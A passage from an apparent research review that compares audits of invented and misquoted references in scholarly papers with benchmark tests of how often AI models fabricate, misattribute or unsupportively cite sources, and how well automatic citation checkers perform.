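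To estimate how many invalid references their program had missed, they rechecked 400 that it had accepted and found none that were invalid. But that result is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.75 per cent, more than 20 times the 0.034 per cent they found.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from the language technology conferences ACL, NAACL and EMNLP in 2024 and 2025. They looked only at references that mentioned these conferences or arXiv, because good catalogues exist for both. Their program flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers. They then checked each paper by hand, stopping once they confirmed one invented reference, so their result counts papers, not references. They confirmed invented references in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28 per cent) and 275 from 2025 (2.59 per cent). At EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences,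 the share was 3.7 per cent.

Counting flagged papers alone would have missed most of that change. The share of papers with at least one flag rose only from 14.3 to 18.1 per cent, because most flags in both years came from scanning errors and other noise. The researchers confirmed an invented reference in about one in 18 papers with a single flag, and in about three in four papers with four or more.

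Sakai and colleagues warn against treating an invented reference as proof that an AI system wrote it. They found a nonexistent paper, "Distraction-based attack prompts", listed in Google Scholar as an ACL 2024 publication. An author who copied that entry would cite a nonexistent source without using a language model.

Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) use the strictest definition of an invented reference in *Testing Our Foundations*, an audit of computing education research. They counted a reference only if repeated searches found no matching publication and it contained demonstrably false details, such as a page range that doesn't exist. Of 113,588 references in papers published since 2021, they identified 464 as suspect and confirmed 30 as invented, in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026. At the field's largest conference, confirmed invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

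Thirteen of the 30 references seem to be complete inventions. The other 17 each combine the title of a real paper with false details, including at least one false author. One gives the correct title, conference and identifier of an article on AI code generation but credits three prominent researchers who did not write it. Under the five grades, that reference is grade 2, misattributed, because the work exists. All 17 would pass a check of titles alone, such as the one Zhao and colleagues used.

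The next table shows how the number or share of affected papers has changed.

| Audit | Field | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedicine | 0.035% of papers (2023) | 0.36% (early 2026) |
| Xu and colleagues | AI and computer security | 0.89% (2020–2024) | 1.61% (2025) |
| Sakai and colleagues | Language technology | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% (2025) |
| Denny and colleagues | Computing education, largest conference | 3 papers (2025) | 7 papers (2026) |

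The four audits' figures are not comparable, because each team searched different catalogues and defined an invented reference differently. Xu and colleagues, for example, included garbled references to real works. But all four teams found an increase, and differences in definition between the audits probably don't explain an increase within each one.

### When the detector is at fault

An audit can also be badly wrong. In January 2026, the first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* reported that 17.0 per cent of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. After a reader questioned the figures, the author repeated the audit and in November published a corrected rate of 0.14 per cent, or 13 fabricated references among 9,012.

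Most of the first audit's errors came from how its program read the papers. It extracted citations from PDF files, where the space between an identifier and the next word often disappears. When "URL" followed a valid identifier, the two merged into a string that led nowhere, and the program recorded it as a hallucinated identifier. Of 154 "broken links", 116 had extra text attached in this way and 33 had lost their endings. The program also mistook fragments of tables and captions for references. The second audit avoided these problems by reading the reference lists from the papers' source files.

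The original program flagged 939 citations. The author could trace 731 of them to an entry in a reference list, and none of those was fabricated. The program also missed all 13 actual fabrications. Nine of them were in the 16 papers, out of 50, from which it had extracted nothing.

Even with better software, people still had to read the entries. In the second audit, the automatic search produced 49 candidates, including only five of the 13 fabrications. The program classed the other eight as partial matches because they closely resembled real works. Nine of the 13 recombine parts of real publications. One cites *Self-Refine*, a real paper, with its correct arXiv identifier but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. A program that checks only the identifier would accept this reference.

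Because invented references are rare, even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false positives. If 14 references in 10,000 are invented, as in the corrected audit, a detector that catches all 14 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the real ones will raise about 100 false alarms, or seven for every invented reference. Existing tools flag sound references far more often than that. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five tools on 104 references, and they wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 sound ones.

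Zhao and colleagues subtract the earlier level, which removes any constant rate of false alarms. Even so, the corrected audit gives some reason to doubt their belief that 0.39 per cent is a minimum for arXiv. The audit's 50 surveys appeared on arXiv between September 2025 and January 2026, in a field where researchers use AI heavily, but their rate of fabricated references was about a third of that figure. Survey writers may be more careful than most. The sample is also small, and 11 of the 13 fabrications come from two papers, so the true uncertainty is wider than the published interval of 0.08 to 0.25 per cent, which treats every reference as independent. One author made all the final judgements, with help from an AI assistant.

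### Misquoted sources in medical papers

To audit quotation errors, researchers usually draw a random sample of references from a few journals, obtain each cited work and compare it with what the citing article says about it. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, pooled 28 such audits. Baethge and Jergas (2025) published an update with 46 audits and 32,074 quotations, where a quotation is any place in the text where an article cites a source.

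| | 2015 review | 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | 28 | 46 |
| Major errors | 11.9% | 8.0% |
| Minor errors | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| All errors | 25.4% | 16.9% |

The drop comes almost entirely from a change in how the error rate is calculated, so it does not mean that authors became more careful. Most of the older audits divided the number of errors by the number of references, while the 2025 review divides it by the number of quotations, which is larger because an article often cites the same reference more than once. Suppose an article has 100 references and cites them 156 times, which is the average ratio in the 2025 review. If 25 of those quotations are wrong, the error rate is 25 per cent per reference but only 16 per cent per quotation. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the 28 older audits per quotation, the overall error rate fell from 25.4 to 17.0 per cent, almost the same as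 the new figure.

*Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* made a similar correction in 2017 and arrived at 14.5 per cent. That figure leaves out most secondary citations, in which a writer cites a review for another researcher's finding, whereas the 2025 total includes them. The current estimate is that about one quotation in six is wrong and one in twelve seriously wrong. Baethge and Jergas found no trend in the error rate among quotations published from 1984 to 2022.

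Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new audit could plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5 to 46 per cent. Some of this variation comes from differences in auditors' standards, especially for minor errors. The average may also be too low. In 22 of the 46 audits, the auditors did not report how many quotations they checked, so Baethge and Jergas estimated the number. Those audits average 12.7 per cent, against 21.5 per cent for the other 24. If some of the 22 teams checked only one quotation per reference, the estimates for those audits are too high, which makes their error rates too low.

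The 2017 review gives examples of these errors. One article cites a work by Lowe as evidence that alcohol increases the risk of oesophageal cancer, but that work is about treatment and does not mention causes, so the source is irrelevant (grade 3). Another says that its patients' blood levels are below those usually associated with kidney failure. It cites a study of lead-poisoned rats in which kidney failure persisted after blood levels had returned to normal, so the source contradicts the claim (grade 4). A third reports no association between retinol in the blood and later cancer, but its source covered only breast cancer and so partially supports the claim (grade 5). The review counts the first two as major errors and the third as minor.

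Baethge and Jergas found only a weak tendency for journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite them, to have fewer errors. Zhao and colleagues found much the same for invented references. The rate differs clearly between journals at the very top and bottom of the scale, but across the broad middle it varies from 0.11 to 0.24 per cent with no consistent pattern.

### The most misquoted papers

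The pooled averages exclude audits of how other authors quote a single paper, because researchers tend to choose a paper they already know people misquote. Jergas and Baethge list three such audits separately. Of 150 citations of an article on hand surgery, 53 contained a major error and 23 a minor one. Only 13 of 32 citations of a 1973 paper on anaesthesia agreed completely with it. Of 121 citations of a paper on primary care, 14 contained errors.

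Porter and Jick's letter on opioid addiction is another such case and the clearest example of possible harm from misquoting a real source. Most later authors who cited it left out that it covered only hospital patients. An audit that scores each citation separately would rate many of these omissions as minor errors, like the retinol example, although any harm came from hundreds of authors repeating the same one.

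Ordinary quotation errors are harder to link to harm. Baethge and Jergas cite a 2020 study in which Baethge rated how much each misquotation mattered to the message of the article that contained it. Baethge rated 21 per cent as highly important, 74 per cent as of intermediate importance and 5 per cent as negligible. These ratings do not measure effects on readers or patients, and Baethge and Jergas acknowledge that there is little firm evidence of such effects.

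### How the two problems compare in size

Audits of invented references count entries in a reference list, while the medical audits of misquotation count claims, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Both kinds of audit cover biomedicine, which allows a rough conversion. An article with 40 references, each cited 1.56 times on average, contains about 62 quotations. At the rates in the 2025 review, around ten of them are wrong, five seriously. At Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27 per cent, there is about one invented reference in every nine such articles. Serious misquotations therefore outnumber invented references by almost 50 to 1.

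That ratio compares quotations from 1984 to 2022 with invented references from a single month in 2025. The medical auditors read the sources in full, while the others relied mainly on title searches, which don't catch references that pair a real title with false authors. But even if the true rate of invention were ten times as high, serious misquotations would still be more than four times as common as invented references.

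The gap between invented references and serious misquotations may be much narrower in the social sciences. At SSRN's rate of 1.91 per cent, a paper with 40 references would contain an average of 0.76 invented ones. If social scientists misquote their sources about as often as medical researchers do, there would be one invented reference for every six or seven serious misquotations. However, SSRN holds mainly working papers, while the medical audits covered journals.

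The rate of misquotation barely changed in four decades, while the rate of invented references increased several-fold within three years. Language models could increase misquotation too, because a writer who accepts a model's reference without checking that it exists is unlikely to have checked what the source says. Baethge and Jergas suspect that their estimate of misquotation will be among the last largely unaffected by AI.

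## Tests of AI systems: how often each failure appears in their answers

Citation faults are far more common in the raw answers of AI systems than in published papers, where audits count only the faults that remain after writing, review and editing. The mix of failures depends largely on whether the system can search. Models that cite from memory invent many of their references. Models that search mostly cite real sources, but those sources often don't support the claims.

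### Models that cite from memory

Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science. Each prompt asked for 10, 20 or 30 references, and the models returned 331,809 usable ones. The researchers checked these with a title-matching program that they also used to audit conference papers, and it rejected 50.3 per cent. They then checked 400 rejected and 400 accepted references by hand and found that the program had wrongly rejected eight and wrongly accepted none.

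| Model | Released | References invalid |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 14.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 23.5% |
| Kimi K2 | September 2025 | 41.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 45.8% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 59.5% |
| ERNIE 4.5 (21B) | June 2025 | 71.9% |
| UI-TARS 1.5 (7B) | April 2025 | 78.6% |
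| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 80.0% |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 87.5% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | June 2025 | 94.9% |

A model's average rate of invalid references is a poor guide to its rate in a particular field. DeepSeek's rate was 2.6 per cent in computer vision but 52.5 per cent in a miscellaneous category. The average across all the models ranged from 28.8 per cent in language processing to 80.2 per cent in digital libraries. Some of the variation came from the prompt. In artificial intelligence, all of Grok's references were invalid, mostly because it had assembled them from parts of the example papers in the prompt.

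The date of the reference mattered even more. Some 27.6 per cent of references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 98.8 per cent of those dated 2025. All the models came out in 2025 or slightly earlier, so their training data can have included few papers from that year.

The prompts also required a fixed number of references, so a model that can't produce enough real ones from memory has to invent the rest. Xu and colleagues therefore present their rates as a controlled baseline, not an estimate of what users encounter in practice.

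In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) collected 69,557 references from ten small and mid-range models and could not confirm 29,028 of them, or 41.7 per cent. Naser calls all of these hallucinated, though many probably refer to real papers but contain mistakes.

The matching rule can count a flawed reference to a real paper as hallucinated. Naser looked up each reference in three catalogues and scored the closest match out of 100. The title is worth up to 60 points, depending on how many words the two titles share, and the authors and the year are worth 20 each. A reference needs 80 points to count as real. Suppose a real paper has a ten-word title, and a model drops two words and gets the year wrong. The reference earns 48 points for the title, 20 for the authors and none for the year. With a total of 68, it counts as hallucinated, although a reader could easily find the paper.

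Of the references that Naser counted as hallucinated, 58.3 per cent scored between 65 and 79, a band that Naser labels "probable real". To test the label, Naser had another model search the web for 75 references from this band, and it found 71. It also found 8 of 75 references that had scored below 65. Counting the whole band as real lowers the overall hallucination rate from 41.7 to 17.4 per cent. Correcting for the errors in both samples barely changes that figure, so about one reference in six does not exist.

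| Model | Unconfirmed, threshold of 80 | Unconfirmed, threshold of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

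The lower threshold shrinks the gap between the best and worst models and changes the ranking. Kimi K2.5 falls from sixth place to last, and Llama 4 Maverick rises from fourth to second. At both thresholds, newer models do not always cite better than older ones. GPT-5 mini improved on GPT-4o mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5.

On the five-grade scale, most of the "probable real" references are misattributed (grade 2), and most of those scoring below 65 are nonexistent (grade 1). The nonexistent ones usually resemble real works. Only 6 per cent of the unconfirmed references, or 2.5 per cent of the total, had no detectable resemblance to any catalogued work. This fits Niimi's account, in which models produce distorted versions of material they have partly memorized.

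At the stricter threshold, the audit's failure rate was 74.1 per cent for requests for recent work and 55.0 per cent for requests for classic papers. Both are above the overall rate of 41.7 per cent, which would be impossible if that rate covered only those two kinds of request. Naser does not explain the discrepancy. Some prompts had the models choose from a list of real papers, and including those answers would lower the overall rate. If they were included, the overall rate understates how often models fail when they cite from memory.

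Naser also asked "unprompted" questions, which explicitly told the models not to cite papers, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. Naser concludes from this that models invent references only when someone asks for them, but the result doesn't show what the models would have done without the instruction.

Two models appear in both tests, and their results vary widely with the method. DeepSeek V3.1 has an invalid rate of 14.2 per cent in the test by Xu and colleagues and 28.9 or 14.0 per cent in Naser's, depending on the threshold. Llama 4 Maverick has 45.8 per cent in the first and 33.5 or 11.8 per cent in the second. DeepSeek has the lower rate in the first test and at one of Naser's thresholds, but Llama has the lower rate at the other.

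Both teams found that real references recur when researchers repeat a request, while invented ones tend to vary. Naser could match only 16.5 per cent of the titles that only one model gave, but 95.6 per cent of those that at least three models gave. Asking several models is therefore an easy first check, although a real but obscure paper may fail it.

How often citations fail also depends on the type of source. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* tested models on a dental exam. In one of the GPT-5 set-ups, about 62 per cent of citations to journal articles passed every check, compared with 36 per cent of citations to books.

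### Links to pages that never existed

Search-augmented models often cite a web page by its address. Rao and colleagues tested the addresses that ten systems by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave when answering 100 research questions. They classed a dead address as stale if the Wayback Machine held an old copy and as invented if it did not. The table shows five of the ten systems.

| System | Addresses tested | Failed to open | Stale | Probably invented |
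|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

The two deep research systems run many searches and write long reports. Gemini's cited an average of 113 web addresses per question, so a typical report contained about 15 that probably never existed.

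Whether a system's dead links are stale or invented may indicate how it produces them. Most of OpenAI Deep Research's dead links had once worked, which suggests that it copied them from an out-of-date search index. Four other OpenAI models, including GPT-4o search preview, had no stale links, so they may have composed some addresses instead of copying them. Each had only about 18 to 35 dead links, however, and Rao and colleagues could not inspect how the systems worked.

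The paper describes its estimates of invented addresses as lower bounds, which is doubtful because the test can overcount. As a footnote acknowledges, the test counts a real address as invented if the page disappeared before the Wayback Machine copied it. The test can also undercount, because it accepts an invented address if the site redirects unknown addresses to a working page. The estimate of 3 to 13 per cent could therefore be too high or too low.

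A second experiment tested 168,021 web addresses that somewhat newer models gave in answers to questions from experts in 32 fields. The share that failed to open was 4.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 9.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures include both stale and invented addresses. Claude's rate was 4.0 per cent in mathematics and 17.4 per cent in healthcare.

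Dead links are also the easiest of these failures to fix. Rao and colleagues gave their link-checking program to three models and let them replace bad links before answering. On 435 questions, the share of links that failed to open fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the program but kept proposing links the program had already flagged, and 7.5 per cent of its final links were still bad.

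The rates below 1 per cent leave out addresses that the program could not classify, often because of a paywall or a site that blocks automated requests. These made up about 20 per cent of the addresses from Claude and GPT-5.1, and 10 per cent of Gemini's. When the researchers opened 600 of the unclassified addresses in a real browser, 11 per cent were dead. If the same share of all unclassified addresses were dead, the rates would rise by about two percentage points for Claude and GPT-5.1, and one for Gemini.

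The program also tests only whether a page exists, and Rao and colleagues did not measure whether the replacements supported the claims.

### Wrong details in references to real papers

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* tests for grade 2 failures in models with search. The researchers gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and authors of 931 real papers and asked for complete references. Of the references, 50.9 per cent were correct in every field. Of all the fields, 10.1 per cent were missing and 6.3 per cent were wrong or partly wrong.

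References with the wrong authors or year usually had the wrong journal and identifier as well, which suggests that the model had used another paper's record. A program that compares only one field with a catalogue would still catch most of these references. Isolated errors, such as a wrong page range, are harder to spot but less likely to stop a reader from finding the paper.

Although the models could search for every paper, they got 92.7 per cent of fields right for highly cited papers, 82.0 per cent for little-cited ones and 65.0 per cent for papers from 2025 and 2026. The researchers attribute the gap to models relying on memory.

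GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7 per cent for those published in 2025 to 34.6 per cent for those from 2026. Its knowledge cutoff can't explain this drop, because the stated cutoff is October 2024, before either group appeared. The researchers attribute the drop to search engines, which had indexed less of the newest work. Gemini 3 Flash got 83.4 per cent of fields right on recent papers, compared with 56.9 per cent for GPT-5 and 54.7 per cent for Claude, so search quality probably matters a good deal.

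Letting the models revise their references against official records raised the share with no errors from 50.9 to 78.3 per cent. As with dead links, the models only had to copy the correct answer from a database.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

No database lists which claims a paper supports, so someone has to read the source to check. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) checked whether each cited source existed and whether it supported the claim. Three models answered unsolved biomedical questions, such as whether treatments that target the brain's waste-clearance system can slow Alzheimer's disease. The models could use ten tools for searching medical and biological databases.

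The models produced 4,863 citations, of which about 35 (0.7 per cent) had an identifier that did not exist. Two language models, GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7, then read the title and abstract of each real source and judged whether it supported the claim fully, partly or not at all. GLM-5.1 was also one of the three models that wrote the answers. Jeong calls a citation "wrong-paper" if the source exists but gives no support to the claim.

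| Model that wrote the answer | Nonexistent | Wrong-paper, judged by GLM-5.1 | Wrong-paper, judged by Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0.2% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.4% | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 15.3% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All three | 0.7% | 15.9% | 10.6% |

The figures for GLM-5.1 as a writer are unreliable because they are based on only 97 real citations. For the other two models, wrong-paper citations were dozens of times as common as invented ones, whichever judge assessed them. The exact rate of wrong-paper citations is less certain, because a human without medical training checked 50 citations and marked fewer of them as wrong-paper than either judge did.

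In one case, a model reported that an mRNA vaccine remained about 91 per cent effective against symptomatic COVID-19 and named the right trial, but the identifier it gave belongs to a study of eye disease. The claim is roughly correct, so this is a misattributed source (grade 2). Other wrong-paper citations point to papers that are irrelevant or that report something different from the claim, so the wrong-paper label covers parts of grades 2, 3 and 4.

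Opus classed 13.0 per cent of citations to publications and 20.3 per cent of citations to trial records as wrong-paper. The combined rate is 13.4 per cent, higher than Opus's final figure of 10.6 per cent. The separate rates probably date from before Jeong fixed a fault that had left about 11 per cent of the claims as fragments with nothing to judge. Citations to trial records may still be more error-prone, since most of the identifiers that GLM-5.1 invented were also trial numbers.

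The total share of faulty citations depends mainly on whether partly supported citations count as faulty. Opus classified 28.1 per cent of citations as partly supported, and GLM-5.1 classified 46.7 per cent that way. Jeong counts none of these as wrong-paper citations. Ten of 25 partly supported citations failed a stricter test, which did not count a source as support if it was only loosely related or covered the wrong population.

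Jeong estimates that applying this rule to every partly supported citation would raise the failure rate to about 25 per cent. The estimate is about 22 per cent if it starts from Opus's corrected figure of 10.6 per cent. With a sample of only 25, anything from about 17 to 27 per cent is plausible.

The five-grade scale is stricter still, because it counts all partial support as a failure. By that standard, about 39 per cent of the real citations fail according to Opus and 63 per cent according to GLM-5.1. The published rate of 15.9 per cent also comes from GLM-5.1 judging the same citations, and is lower only because it uses a less strict definition of failure.

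Among answers that met Jeong's criteria for evidence, 73 per cent of those with a wrong-paper citation also cited a source that supported the claim it was cited for. A reader who opens only one link may therefore form too good or too bad an impression of the answer.

### Sources in news answers

In 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, had journalists assess how AI assistants answered questions about the news. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries examined more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

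In the EBU and BBC study, journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 per cent of answers. They appeared in 72 per cent of Gemini's answers but in fewer than 25 per cent of those from any other assistant, so Gemini accounts for much of the overall rate.

These figures can't be compared directly with Jeong's rates per citation. They are counted per answer, and an answer with five citations has five chances to fail. They also include answers with no citations, a case outside the five grades.

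The study has no separate rate for each grade, but *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) gives examples that cover most of the scale. ChatGPT linked to a nonexistent Wikipedia article on "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040", a grade 1 failure. Gemini wrote that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items", but its White House source described the tariffs as punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. This is a misreported source, grade 4. ChatGPT also reported seven bird flu cases in the UK and Europe, although the figure was for the UK alone. This stretches a finding beyond its scope, the same mistake as dropping "over 65" from the veltorin claim, but the toolkit lists it as an accuracy error, not a sourcing error.

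There are signs of improvement. ASIS, an association of security professionals, compares the study with an earlier one by the BBC and reports that the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 to 37 per cent. The 37 per cent presumably covers only the BBC's part of the later study, since the overall figure was 45 per cent. The EBU has been looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. The answers date from around mid-2025, and all four companies have changed their products since.

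### Whether retrieval removes failures or moves them

Retrieval can increase the number of later-grade failures even if the model reads sources as well as before. Suppose a model without search gives 100 references, of which 40 are invented (grade 1), and 15 per cent of the 60 real ones, or 9, do not support their claims (later grades). If search cuts the invented references to one and the model reads no better than before, 15 per cent of the 99 real sources, or about 15, will not support their claims. Total failures fall from 49 to 16, but later-grade failures rise from 9 to 15.

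The evidence fits this pattern but does not prove it. DeepSeek V3.1 invented about 14 per cent of its references when Xu and colleagues tested it, and DeepSeek-V4 invented 0.2 per cent of its identifiers when it had Jeong's tools. But the two tests used different versions of the model, different subjects and different kinds of request. Xu and colleagues also found that turning on web search had no consistent effect on invented references, but they turned on step-by-step reasoning at the same time, so their result does not isolate the effect of search.

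A search tool also makes little difference if the model does not use it. On one of Jeong's harder sets of questions, GLM-5.1 gave 65 per cent of its answers without calling any tool, and DeepSeek-V4 gave 62 per cent. Many of the trial numbers that GLM-5.1 invented were in answers it described as based on its training knowledge.

The clearest test would give one model the same questions with and without search, then check whether each cited source exists and supports the answer. Wu and colleagues came close with SourceCheckup, a system for assessing medical answers, described in *Nature Communications* in 2025. According to Rao and colleagues' summary of the results, 40 to 70 per cent of the web addresses from models without search were valid, while models with retrieval did not invent addresses. In Rao and colleagues' own tests, however, some systems with retrieval did invent addresses. *When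 fluency outpaces provenance* notes that some answers in the SourceCheckup study were not fully supported by their sources even when the model used retrieval.

Jeong ran part of such a test by comparing GLM-5.1's answers with and without tools. On the criteria that require real supporting evidence, the model scored 19.3 per cent without tools and 17.1 per cent with them, so retrieval brought no visible gain. But those scores apply to whole answers, and Jeong does not report how many citations in the answers without tools were invented or unsupported.

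Jeong separately checked the benchmark's reference answers, which a language model had written. Practically all the papers cited were real, but in a sample of about 360 citations, roughly 74 per cent did not support the claim.

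## How well automatic checkers tell the grades apart

Automatic checkers do two tasks. Some match a reference to a catalogue, which can expose nonexistent and misattributed sources (grades 1 and 2). Others compare a claim with a passage from its source, which can expose irrelevant sources, misreported sources and partial support (grades 3 to 5). A checker that is good at one task may be useless for the other. For example, a catalogue check would have passed nearly all the citations in Jeong's biomedical test, including those whose sources existed but did not support the claim.

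### Matching a reference to a catalogue

A program that checks references has to read each one, find the record that fits it best and decide whether any differences matter. CiteAudit, by Shi and colleagues, does this in four stages:

1. A model that can read page images extracts the title, authors, venue, year and identifier of each reference.
2. The program compares the reference with those it has already verified and accepts a very close match.
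3. If there is none, it searches the web, opens the top results, and has a language model compare them with the reference.
4. If the web results don't confirm the reference, it looks in Google Scholar, publishers' pages and similar records, and the model compares again. A reference that fails this stage counts as fake.

The comparing model may use only the search results, not its own memory. For academic works, it must reject a title if even one word differs, but it accepts initials instead of first names and "et al." instead of a full author list.

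Shi and colleagues tested this pipeline and seven other checkers on 6,475 real references and 2,967 fake ones, in two sets. The generated set has 3,586 references from official bibliographic records and 2,500 fakes, which the researchers made by altering such records. Of the fakes, 1,000 have a wrong title, 1,000 wrong authors, and 500 a wrong venue, year or identifier. The real-world set has 2,889 sound references and 467 faulty ones that occurred naturally. The table shows five of the eight checkers. The other three, all open models, had lower F1 scores on the real-world set.

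| Checker | Fakes caught, generated / real-world | Sound references flagged, generated / real-world | F1, generated / real-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97.1% / 95.1% | 3.8% / 5.2% | 0.959 / 0.838 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% / 75.2% | 14.2% / 14.3% | 0.769 / 0.571 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% / 74.7% | 93.8% / 26.2% | 0.594 / 0.444 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% / 78.4% | 0% / 47.7% | 0.955 / 0.331 |
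| GPTZero | 72.4% / 72.4% | 17.4% / 47.0% | 0.734 / 0.313 |

Every F1 score is lower on the real-world set than on the generated set, but not always because the checker did worse. Gemini caught the same share of fakes and wrongly flagged the same share of sound references in both sets. Its F1 fell by 0.2 only because fakes make up 14 per cent of the real-world set, compared with 41 per cent of the generated set, so a larger share of its flags were false alarms. GPTZero, a commercial service, also caught the same share of fakes in both sets, but it wrongly flagged almost half of the sound references in the real-world set, up from 17.4 per cent in the generated set. The lower share of fakes alone would have reduced its F1 to about 0.52, and the higher false-alarm rate reduced it further, to 0.313.

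Shi and colleagues treat GPTZero's equal catch rates as evidence that their generated fakes resemble natural ones. That may be right, but the sound references in the generated set are clean official records, while many in the real-world set come from authors' own reference lists, which are messier. This could explain why GPTZero and GPT-5.2 raised far more false alarms on the real-world set, although Claude raised far fewer. The general-purpose models may also have answered partly from memory. When Shi and colleagues examined such models through their web interfaces, the models didn't reliably search even when told to.

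In a list with only one faulty reference in 100, even CiteAudit would raise more than five false alarms for every fault it caught.

These scores show little about whether checkers can separate grade 1 from grade 2. At least 1,500 of the generated fakes are real works with wrong authors or other details, so the generated set mainly tests grade 2. A plain verdict of "fake" also doesn't tell an author whether to delete a reference or correct it. Misra and Udandarao (2026), in *Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs (Student Abstract)*, propose three labels instead: valid, partially valid and hallucinated. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) introduces CiteTracer, a checker with 12 codes, and criticises earlier detectors for having no verdict for cases the evidence doesn't settle. Such a verdict would suit real works that a search fails to find, which caused many of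 the false alarms in Xu and colleagues' audit.

Once a checker has found the right record, correcting the reference is fairly safe. The lookup tool in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* greatly increased the share of fully correct references and had a regression rate of only 0.8 per cent, meaning it rarely introduced an error into something that was already right.

### Naming the error when the passage is supplied

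Checking support takes more steps. The program has to work out which part of the sentence the citation covers, obtain the source, find the relevant passage and compare it with that part of the sentence. VeriCite, the dataset by Liu and colleagues, tests only the comparison. Eight recent models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, received 1,453 citing sentences, each with the relevant passage, and definitions of the nine error categories. For each sentence, they had to choose one of the categories or "Correct". The table gives the range of F1 scores across the eight models when they reasoned step by step before answering.

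| Category | Grade | Citations | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Evidence | 3 | 431 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Correct | – | 504 | 0.78–0.86 |
| Numeric Error | 4 | 85 | 0.73–0.87 |
| Opposite | 4 | 92 | 0.62–0.75 |
| Entity Error | 4 | 116 | 0.39–0.55 |
| Over-Specific | 4 | 61 | 0.17–0.52 |
| Over-Generalization | 5 | 74 | 0.28–0.53 |
| Partial Evidence | 5 | 25 | 0.19–0.43 |
| Tortured Phrase | – | 47 | 0.26–0.82 |

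The remaining 18 citations are in the category "Other", on which almost every model scored zero.

These low category scores seem to reflect mislabelled errors more than missed ones. A category's F1 also falls when a model detects an error but mislabels it. Labelling an over-generalisation as "Partial Evidence" lowers a model's F1 in both categories, though the label still warns the reader of a problem. When Liu and colleagues reduced the same answers to "correct" or "incorrect", every model had a macro-F1 above 89 per cent.

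It is uncertain how much better the models score when the error categories are merged, because the published scores conflict. Merging doesn't change the "Correct" label, so its F1 should stay the same. The highest F1 for "Correct" is 0.86, so even with a perfect score on the merged "incorrect" label, the macro-F1 could be at most 0.93, the average of 0.86 and 1. Yet seven of the eight models have a reported macro-F1 above 0.93, up to 0.967, and the eighth, Claude, exceeds the limit set by its own F1 for "Correct".

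The conflict matters most for grade 5. According to the correct-or-incorrect scores, the models misclassified between 32 and 75 of the 1,453 citations. The dataset has 99 citations with over-generalisation or partial evidence, so even the worst model must have flagged at least 24 of them, and the best at least 67. But the F1 scores for "Correct" imply at least 120 misclassified citations per model, so a model could have missed all 99. Partial Evidence is a particularly weak test because it has only 25 examples. A model could miss every one and lose less than two percentage points of overall accuracy.

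Step-by-step reasoning helped the models classify errors much more than it helped them detect errors. Across the seven models that could run with or without it, reasoning raised macro-F1 by an average of 13 points when they chose among ten labels, but by only 1.4 points when they chose between two. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's F1 on over-generalisation rose from 0.03 to 0.39 with reasoning. Only Claude did slightly worse with it.

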